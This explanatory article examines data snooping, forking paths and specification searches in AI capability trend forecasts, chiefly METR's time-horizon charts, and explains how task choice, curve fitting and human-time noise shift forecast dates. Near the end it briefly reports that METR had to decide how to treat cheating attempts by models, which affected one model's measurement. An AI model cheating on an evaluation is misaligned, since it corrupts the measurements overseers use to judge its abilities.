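# Data snooping and overfitting in AI capability trend forecasts

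## What a trend-line forecast is and how searching spoils it

A trend-line forecast fits a line or curve to a series of past measurements and extends it to a future date. Forecasters use the method to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as completing software projects that would take a person a month. Every such forecast depends on choices about which AI models to include, where to start and what curve to draw. An analyst who makes those choices after seeing the data may end up with a line that fits the past closely but predicts the future poorly. Researchers in econometrics and finance encountered this problem long ago in market data and built tests for it. Some of those tests carry over to AI, though AI series are much shorter than the ones the tests were designed for.

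### What the charts plot

Many of these forecasts start from benchmark scores, which analysts plot against models' release dates. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is the share that a model solves. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says models usually do badly on a benchmark when it comes out. Developers then improve them until scores approach the maximum and are no longer very informative. Comparing models from 2017 and 2025 therefore means relying on intuition to compare results on different tests. One way around this is an index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Analysts measure its slope in points per year.

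METR measures AI capability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) plotted the time horizons of frontier models, those at or near the best measured performance when they were released. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and growth at a steady percentage rate appears as a straight line.

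The third kind of series tracks an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts plot it on a logarithmic axis too. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR's method fits two curves, one after the other. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between about a second and about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

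For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$. The fit estimates two numbers for each model. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, its odds of success are 12 divided by the task length in hours. The odds are even on a 12-hour task, four to one (80%) on a 3-hour task, and one to four (20%) on a 48-hour task. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons,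 which corresponds to a $\beta$ between roughly 0.8 and 1.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task, or that it can work unattended for two hours.

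The second fit runs an ordinary least-squares line through the logarithm of every model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. To get a margin of error, Kwa and colleagues redrew the tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time; the 95% interval ran from 166 to 240 days.

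The slope of the trend line is more reliable than the individual points on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move single horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues explain that an easier sample of tasks raises the horizons of all models together, which shifts the whole line up without changing its slope much. Human time may still not be the right measure of difficulty, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

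### From a line to a date

Turning the line into a date takes one formula:

$$\text{months to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current level}}$$

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. A common target is one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months at seven months per doubling and about 15 months at four. Counting from February 2026, when METR posted the estimate, the horizon would reach the target in spring 2028 at the slower rate and spring 2027 at the faster one. Analysts dispute which rate describes recent progress, and the answer depends partly on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite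 in January, most horizons stayed within their old intervals, but the growth trend changed slightly.

The same arithmetic converts other gaps into time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, treats the gap between 50% and 80% reliability as two doublings, so a task that models complete half the time today becomes one they complete 80% of the time 14 months later. In the interview, Rein worked backwards from two hours in September 2025 to one hour early that year, half an hour in spring 2024 and fifteen minutes in the middle of 2023. Exact seven-month steps give February 2025, July 2024 and December 2023, so rounding made his last date about half a year too early.

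The starting point of the count also matters. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, and at 207 days each, they end around the close of 2028. The central estimate in Kwa and colleagues was mid-2029. They extended the fitted line, and o3 was above that line, so a count that starts at o3 reaches 167 hours earlier.

In either case, the target lies far outside the data. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is ten times that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

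### How a good fit can come from luck

Each forecast comes from a *specification*, a complete set of choices (data, start date, curve, estimation method) that yields a predicted date. Data that the analyst used to choose or fit the specification are *in-sample*, and all other data are *out-of-sample*.

A close in-sample fit is easy to get. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. A polynomial with seven coefficients passes exactly through all seven points and can go in any direction after the last one. This is called *overfitting*. The curve follows noise in the past data, so it fits that data better than it forecasts new results. A straight line has only two coefficients, so it is much less able to overfit. But an analyst who fits a line to each of fifty selections of models and keeps the neatest one brings back the risk of overfitting.

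The usual statistical check against luck starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default explanation that the data would have to rule out, for example that the growth rate has not changed. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about six times in a thousand if o3 belonged to the same trend as the earlier models.

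That reading is correct for a single comparison that the analyst picked in advance. But suppose the analyst would have remarked on any of twelve models that strayed that far. If the models stray independently, the chance that at least one does is about 7%. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*, and it grows quickly with the number of comparisons. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Still, there was a decent reason to look at o3 in particular, because it was among the newest models in the data, and the result held up under a different way of scoring the tasks.

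*Data snooping* means using the same data both to choose a specification and to judge how good it is. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, regards it as practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. For example, forecasters can't rerun the years since 2019 to see whether time horizons would double as fast again.

White illustrates the problem with a swindle. A promoter sends a free stock-market newsletter to a large number of people. In half of the copies he predicts that the market will rise next week, and in the other half that it will fall. Each week he writes again only to the people who received the correct prediction, splitting them in half the same way. If he starts with 10,240 people, ten are left after ten weeks, and each has seen ten correct predictions in a row. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing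 that, so any of the ten could calculate a p-value of about 0.001 and subscribe. That p-value would be valid for a forecaster the reader had picked beforehand, but it is worthless here because the scheme produces ten perfect records whatever the market does, and the ten readers never hear from the other 10,230.

White's Reality Check corrects for searching by using a different null hypothesis. It tests whether the best model in the whole search beats a simple baseline model by more than luck explains.

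### One analyst's search and everybody's

A single analyst can at least keep a list of what they tried. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included a chart of capability-index scores for Anthropic's models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, had an AI model redraw the chart several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, with only the Opus family, with the largest family of each period, and with new trend lines that left out the smaller Sonnet models. The versions suggest somewhat different interpretations. dprkay accepts METR's case that a one-off jump alone cannot explain the data, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Readers can weigh this finding because dprkay posted all the versions. If only the last chart had appeared,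 readers could not have known that others had been tried.

Nobody keeps such a list for a whole community. Many people plot AI progress, each perhaps making one honest attempt, and the striking charts spread. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of METR's chart as "posted and reposted to death" on X. Readers who see only the charts that spread are in the same position as the ten subscribers. White points out that an analyst who wants to account for other people's searches also needs their results. Those results are unavailable for charts that people made but never posted.

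This worry applies less to METR's original line than to its many later versions. METR published its method in March 2025, and every model released since then has supplied data that nobody could have used in choosing it. A version with a new start date or an added bend, fitted in 2026 to data up to 2026, could have been chosen because it matched that data.

### Four claims that need separate tests

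People who share a trend chart tend to make several claims at once, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The least demanding claim is that a trend exists. Time horizons have grown from two seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300 or nearly twelve doublings. That is enough to reject the null hypothesis of no growth under any reasonable choice of start date or curve.

A claim that the rate has changed compares the slopes before and after a *breakpoint*, the date of the supposed change. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development). According to this summary, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The interval excludes 1, which would mean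 no change. But if October 2025 was chosen by looking at the same scores, the interval is too narrow. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A trend bends when its growth rate keeps changing. The rate may keep rising, as in *superexponential growth*, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, or keep falling, so that the trend levels off. Over a handful of AI models, a bend can look just like a single change of rate, but the two diverge when extended over the period being forecast.

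A claim that a trend will reach a threshold by a given date depends on the most assumptions. The starting level, rate and shape must all be right and stay right, and the threshold must mean what readers think it means. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the last assumption. It uses ECI scores to estimate METR-style horizons at 80% success, and its estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Testing how well a line fits METR's tasks could not detect such a gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or close to three years at seven months per doubling.

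## Listing the choices behind a forecast

The first step in checking a trend forecast is to list every choice that could reasonably have been made differently. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to this kind of checking, that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis involved many "somewhat arbitrary choices".

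For a time-horizon forecast, the list has at least eight entries:

| Choice | METR's main forecast, March 2025 | Reasonable alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | 170 tasks | The larger suite of January 2026; another benchmark with human times |
| Success threshold | 50% | 80% |
| Models included | 11 frontier models | Every model measured; one developer's models |
| Transformation | Logarithm of the horizon | The horizon in minutes |
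| Start date | 2019 | 2023; 2024 |
| Curve | Straight line on a log scale | A line that steepens; an S-curve that levels off |
| Estimator | Ordinary least squares | Weighted least squares; a single model of all task results |
| Target | 167 hours | A working week; a working year |

Some seemingly technical choices have large effects. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm. If a curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon at 20 seconds, the error is large on a log scale because the estimate is ten times too high. Without the logarithm, the error is only 18 seconds, while a 10% error on o3's 110-minute horizon is 11 minutes. The early models therefore have almost no influence on a fit in minutes.

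The target is also a choice. The 167-hour month counts only working time. A calendar month has about 730 hours, and reaching that would take just over two more doublings, or about 15 months if each doubling takes seven months.

The list should also state the rule for which models count. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, defines a frontier model as one with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, which gives five models in METR's first data release and ten in its second. The pool of candidates depends partly on METR's staff time, since METR may skip some model releases.

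It helps to record why each choice was made and which way it is likely to push the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for one forecast's start date, which coincides with the introduction of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). The paper calls that date "in some sense maximally pessimistic".

### One analysis can still be a search

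Fitting only one line does not rule out data snooping, because the analyst's choices may still depend on the data. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a test result as $T(y; \phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for the analyst's choices. The p-value is valid if the analyst fixes $\phi$ in advance, but not if they run many tests and report the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers fall in between, with $T(y; \phi(y))$. They run one test, but would have run a different one on different data. This does not feel like searching, because each step seems obvious given the data.

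Two psychology papers about the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal and year, divided the cycle differently. One, on whether women wear red or pink, compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect across all women. The other, on voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects for single and married women. Both reported statistically significant results using their own choices of days and groups.

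Suppose an AI forecaster sees that time horizons rose faster in 2024 and fits a line from January of that year, reasoning that developers had changed how they train models. If the rise had come in 2023, the same forecaster might have started the line at GPT-4's release, for an equally good reason. The forecaster ran one regression, but its p-value is valid only if they would have started in 2024 whatever the data looked like.

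METR also chose its start date after seeing some results. Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. With only the 2024 models, it was about three months, so they judged that any extrapolation would be fragile. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2. Extending the series this way is only a slight concern, because they wrote the tasks without seeing how AI models performed on them, and the older models could have contradicted the trend. The doubling time was 212 days for the full series and 191 days for the recent models on the longer tasks.

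Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter little where real differences are large and measurement error is small. Forking paths therefore cast little doubt on the claim that time horizons have grown, but they matter more for a claim that the slope changed in the past two years, because that claim depends on a few models.

### Counting the specifications

Suppose an auditor settles on three success thresholds, two task suites, six start dates, four curves and three rules for including models. Multiplying these gives 432 specifications.

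The 432 attempts are far from independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes that METR's two suites share 155 tasks, out of 170 in the first and 228 in the second. In the March 2025 paper, changing the success threshold from 50% to 80% moved the doubling time only from 212 to 213 days.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, deal with the same problem in finance, where analysts can try millions of trading strategies on past prices. Their approximation for the *effective number of trials*, the number of independent attempts that a larger set of similar attempts amounts to, is

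$$N_{\text{eff}} = \rho + (1 - \rho)N$$

where $N$ is the number of trials and $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. If the trials are unrelated, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$, and if they are identical it equals 1. With 432 specifications and a $\rho$ of 0.9, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 432, or about 44. An analyst can use that number to discount a striking result for the search behind it.

The answer depends heavily on $\rho$, falling from about 87 at a correlation of 0.8 to 23 at 0.95 and 5 at 0.99. The 0.9 in this example is an assumption. It would be hard to measure because each trend specification yields only one date, whereas a trading strategy has a long record of returns to correlate with those of other strategies. An auditor could estimate the correlation by redrawing the tasks and models at random many times, refitting all 432 specifications each time and correlating the resulting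 dates, but with about a dozen models the estimate would be noisy.

The formula's second weakness is that if the auditor lists every specification twice, $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises from 44 to 87 even though the search has not grown. It is probably best to read 44 as dozens rather than hundreds.

Forecasts can also disagree even when their effective number is small. Horizons at 80% success are about five times shorter than those at 50%, so if both double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any target about 16 months after the 50% horizon. The two forecasts would still count as little more than one trial, because they would rise and fall together in almost every redraw.

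### Running every specification

The obvious next step is to run the analysis under every combination of these choices. Steegen et al. (2016) call this a *multiverse analysis* and demonstrated it on the voting study that Gelman and Loken had criticised. The study had two surveys, and they found 120 reasonable ways to prepare the data from the first and 210 for the second. The original analysis of the first survey had found a link between fertility and religiosity with a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second survey, 88 of the 210 versions did, and much of the variation came from how to classify women who were dating one partner.

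Steegen et al. varied only how the data were prepared, but they note that analysts can also vary the statistical model. An audit of a trend forecast needs to vary both. Steegen et al. also advise including only plausible options, so an auditor could leave out a straight line through the untransformed time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found fits poorly.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) adds a chart and a test. The chart sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one underneath it. The paper's example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. Most showed more deaths, but only 37 supported the finding with statistical significance.

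For the test, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and run all 1,728 specifications again. Repeating this many times shows what the whole curve looks like when names have no effect. Shuffling suits AI trends less well because nobody assigns release dates to AI models at random. They recommend bootstrapping for data of that kind. To test a claimed speed-up, an auditor could simulate many series that follow one steady trend with realistic noise, run all 432 specifications on each, and count how often the results favour a speed-up as strongly as the real ones do.

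### What METR varied in 2025

The first version of METR's paper, from March 2025, included a sensitivity analysis of the date at which AI reaches a one-month horizon. For each source of uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the data and recalculated the date each time. They varied five things:

- **Tasks:** they redrew the set of tasks.
- **Runs:** they redrew the models' attempts at each task.
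- **Models:** they redrew the set of models.
- **Weighting and regularisation:** they tried ten combinations of settings, with and without extra weight for diverse tasks, and with a stronger or weaker penalty on extreme logistic fits.
- **Human times:** they multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times had varied.

Combining these gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, centred on late 2029. The revised paper, which added o3, moved the centre to mid-2029. Most of the spread came from redrawing tasks and runs. When Kwa and colleagues repeated the exercise using only the six models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They trusted this result much less because it was based on so few models.

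The analysis made ten thousand changes per row, nearly all of which imitated chance variation in the data. Only the weighting and regularisation row changed the analyst's choices, and it had ten combinations, so the multiverse was small. Every forecast used the same 50% threshold, 167-hour target and straight line on a log scale. Redrawing the models could drop or repeat a model but could not add one that the frontier rule had excluded. The analysis also left out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the larger part of their uncertainty.

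They checked some of the other choices separately, including the 80% threshold, other curves, and estimated training dates in place of release dates. But they did not test these together in a grid, and they used an appendix's worth of such checks to help choose the final method. That is sensible research practice, but it means the checks were part of the search for a method. They tried a hyperbolic curve, which steepens over time even on a log scale, but it fitted poorly. They left out curves with more parameters, such as a double exponential, because they judged eleven models too few to support them.

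*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its paper, describes the results as not especially sensitive to the tasks, models or other choices it investigated. It also reports that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data moves the forecast date for one-month tasks about 2.5 years earlier, a shift larger than the width of the 80% interval, which is about two years. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the summary defends leaving a steepening curve out of the forecast, partly by arguing that the 2027 and 2029–2030 dates already roughly bracketed the team's uncertainty. If so, readers need both dates, because the main interval alone is too narrow to show that uncertainty.

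An outside check found the same pattern. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is one of the paper's task suites) dropped the tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people. With or without those tasks, the trend line reached month-long tasks before 2030 when fitted to all models, and before 2028 when fitted only to models since GPT-4o.

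The start date matters much more than the tasks because it affects the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, while most choices about tasks affect the line's level. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

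### Whether an open list needs a correction

An analyst who publishes all 432 results doesn't need to correct them if the only claim is that these specifications give this range of dates, since readers can see every result. But someone will usually pick out one result, often the earliest date, and that result then needs the same correction as if the analyst had picked it.

Counting results does not avoid the problem. Even if 90 per cent of specifications show a speed-up, the evidence may be weak, because all of them use much the same AI models and one unusual model could change most of the results at once. Steegen et al. caution that a multiverse analysis does not measure the strength of evidence, so the joint test from Simonsohn and colleagues is useful.

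Analysts can also slant the list itself by adding or omitting specifications selectively, as *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* points out. In the example above, if four of the six start dates fall in 2024 or later, 288 of the 432 specifications describe only the recent trend. The paper proposes collecting the options from many people. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to the whole set in advance, which an AI forecaster could do before the next models' results arrive.

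The $N$ in the formula is also a minimum, because no list can include other people's unpublished attempts. METR released its data and code, so anyone can refit the trend, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they replaced METR's logistic curves with more flexible ones.

An auditor can still estimate how large the hidden search would have to be to explain a result. For a claimed change in the trend with a p-value of 0.006, the figure Kwa and colleagues reported for o3, it would take about 115 independent attempts to have an even chance of finding at least one result that extreme by luck. If the specifications have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, it would take about 1,140 of them, or a hundred people trying eleven or twelve each. A search of that size is quite plausible for a chart as widely shared as METR's. This is a bigger worry for a breakpoint that someone noticed in 2026 than for o3,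 which Kwa and colleagues had reason to single out.

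## Checking how much the data points depend on the analyst

Each point on a time-horizon chart is an estimate, and another analyst could reasonably choose different tasks, human completion times or success curves. METR published two notes on this in early 2026, when the strongest models were approaching the limits of its tasks.

In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval covers 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Earlier models' intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because the models' results on the tasks are correlated.

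### Level errors and slope errors

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the horizon of any one model. A *level error* shifts every horizon by the same proportion and leaves that slope unchanged. When measured horizons are $c$ times the true ones, the forecast date is too early by

$$\text{doubling time} \times \log_2 c$$

If the true horizons are 40% lower than the measured ones, $c$ is 1/0.6, or 0.74 of a doubling. Correcting the error delays the forecast by about three months if horizons double every four months, or about five months if they double every seven. The delay is the same however far away the target is.

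A *slope error* grows or shrinks with capability, so it changes the doubling time as well. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1.5 hours and another, released a year later, has 12 hours. The horizon then doubles every four months, and a 167-hour horizon is 15 months away. If the first figure is right but the second should be 7.2 hours, the doubling time is 5.3 months and the target is 24 months away. This 40% correction to the second figure delays the forecast date by nine months, compared with three months if both figures were cut by 40%.

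Over a longer period, the same error matters much less. Going from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 12 hours in early 2026 takes 14.4 doublings, or one about every 5.8 months. If the last figure is cut to 7.2 hours, the doubling time rises to 6.1 months. An error in the newest points can create much of an apparent speed-up while barely affecting the long-run trend.

Several disputed conventions mainly affect the level of the trend line rather than its slope. The January note estimates that averaging people's times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make those times about 25% longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which is about half a doubling at most. But level errors can also be large. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. At seven months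 per doubling, a forecaster who applied the software trend to visual computer tasks would predict each horizon three to four years too early, even if the slope were right.

### The curve behind each horizon

In its March note, METR tests the modelling choices on about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Until 3 March 2026, METR's logistic fit for each AI model included a regularisation penalty that discouraged steep curves. METR now describes this as a mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

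A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, but the penalty made every curve too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. A strong model solves most of the tasks in the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. Suppose its success rate is 80% on two-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at 8 hours if its steepness $\beta$ is 1, and at 11.3 hours if $\beta$ is 0.8.

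Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One allowed for a small chance that models fail even trivial tasks, and several smoothed the results without assuming a particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the time horizon estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. A factor of 1.5 is a little over two months of progress if horizons double every four months. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the estimates generally stayed within the existing intervals.

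METR compared the methods with *cross-validation*, which tests a fit on data left out of it. For each model, METR left out one task family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's results on the missing family. It left out whole families because similar tasks in the fitting data could make a method look more accurate than it is. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same $\beta$ for every model. Estimating a separate $\beta$ for each model added more noise than useful information.

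Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the common slope did better than METR's original method on all but one. They then improved on the common slope by fitting one flexible relationship between human time and difficulty, shared by all the models. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted them separately to each model. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fits were nearly the same.

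These results give an analyst a reason to prefer the common slope regardless of the date it produces. But the tests only measure how well a curve predicts results on other tasks in the suite, so they cannot show whether the trend will continue with future models.

### A few tasks can move a horizon

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. Running the same tasks more times doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

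In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, the user shash42 criticised how much people inferred from a small part of the suite. Frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, a range with only 14 tasks in the original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 argued that a developer could raise its measured horizon, perhaps inadvertently, by training on the skills that these few tasks need.

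The post also suggested that the logistic formula almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend. The employee attributed this to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a log scale and models' scores on the tasks rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter dropped the formula and estimated success rates from tasks of similar length, which gave wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

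These replies answer the objection to the formula well, but the objection about training is harder to answer, and METR partly accepts it. Kwa pointed out in the January note that developers can train on anything a computer can grade, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. A coauthor of the original paper also agreed in the comments that the number and distribution of tasks were among the method's main limitations.

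METR checked whether models did better on tasks they could have seen in training. It had published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in its suite. Leaving those out changed most 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time.

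Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the model is just unusually good at this type of task. Even so, four tasks made a difference equivalent to about three months of progress.

### Uncertain human times

METR's measurements of task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks have no valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this is more common among the long tasks.

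This noise gives models too much credit for solving the tasks recorded as longest, because the times for those tasks are more likely to be too high. In its crudest check, METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

A second check used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added extra noise to the task lengths, making 200 datasets at each noise level, and recalculated the horizons. It then measured how the horizon changed as the noise increased and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the standard method's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It reduced the common-slope estimate, which was lower to begin with, by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. With private tasks alone, the corrected estimates ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes.

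METR is very uncertain about the size of this correction and cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. SIMEX has the same weakness as a trend forecast, because it extends a fitted curve into a region with no data.

According to these estimates, noise in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. If so, the noise distorts the trend's slope and makes recent growth look too fast. In Kwa's note, his METR colleague Tom Cunningham also warns that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. Systematic errors in judging their length could distort the estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

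The bias could also run the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the chart would understate recent growth. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

### Errors near the top of the suite

A suite is *saturated* when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes them well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so strong models fail few tasks, which makes it hard to tell where their success rate drops. One commenter on shash42's post noted that Opus 4.5 averaged 75% and GPT-5 averaged 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. At that level, a scoring error of a few percentage points can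 change the estimated horizon by a large part of a doubling.

Saturation probably causes slope errors, because the old penalty, the failures on easy tasks and the noisy task lengths all raised 50% horizons most for the models nearest the top of the suite. Suppose horizons appear to double every four months for a year, but the true doubling time is still seven months. The last horizon would have to be 2.4 times too high, so the correct value would be 59% lower. That is just inside the range METR could not rule out for noise in task lengths. Over two years, the last horizon would have to be almost six times too high, and none of METR's checks suggests an error that large. Measurement error could therefore explain a one-year speed-up much more easily than a two-year one.

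Saturation can also hide progress among the most capable models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. A chart that shows this minimum as an ordinary point may make growth look slower than it was.

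Some strong models have no data point. After the May 2026 update that added Mythos Preview, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. Analysts also have to decide how to treat cheating attempts by models. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this decision.

Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart that used the 228-task suite. When METR (2026) assessed the later Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

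METR has since changed the suite again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update from Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

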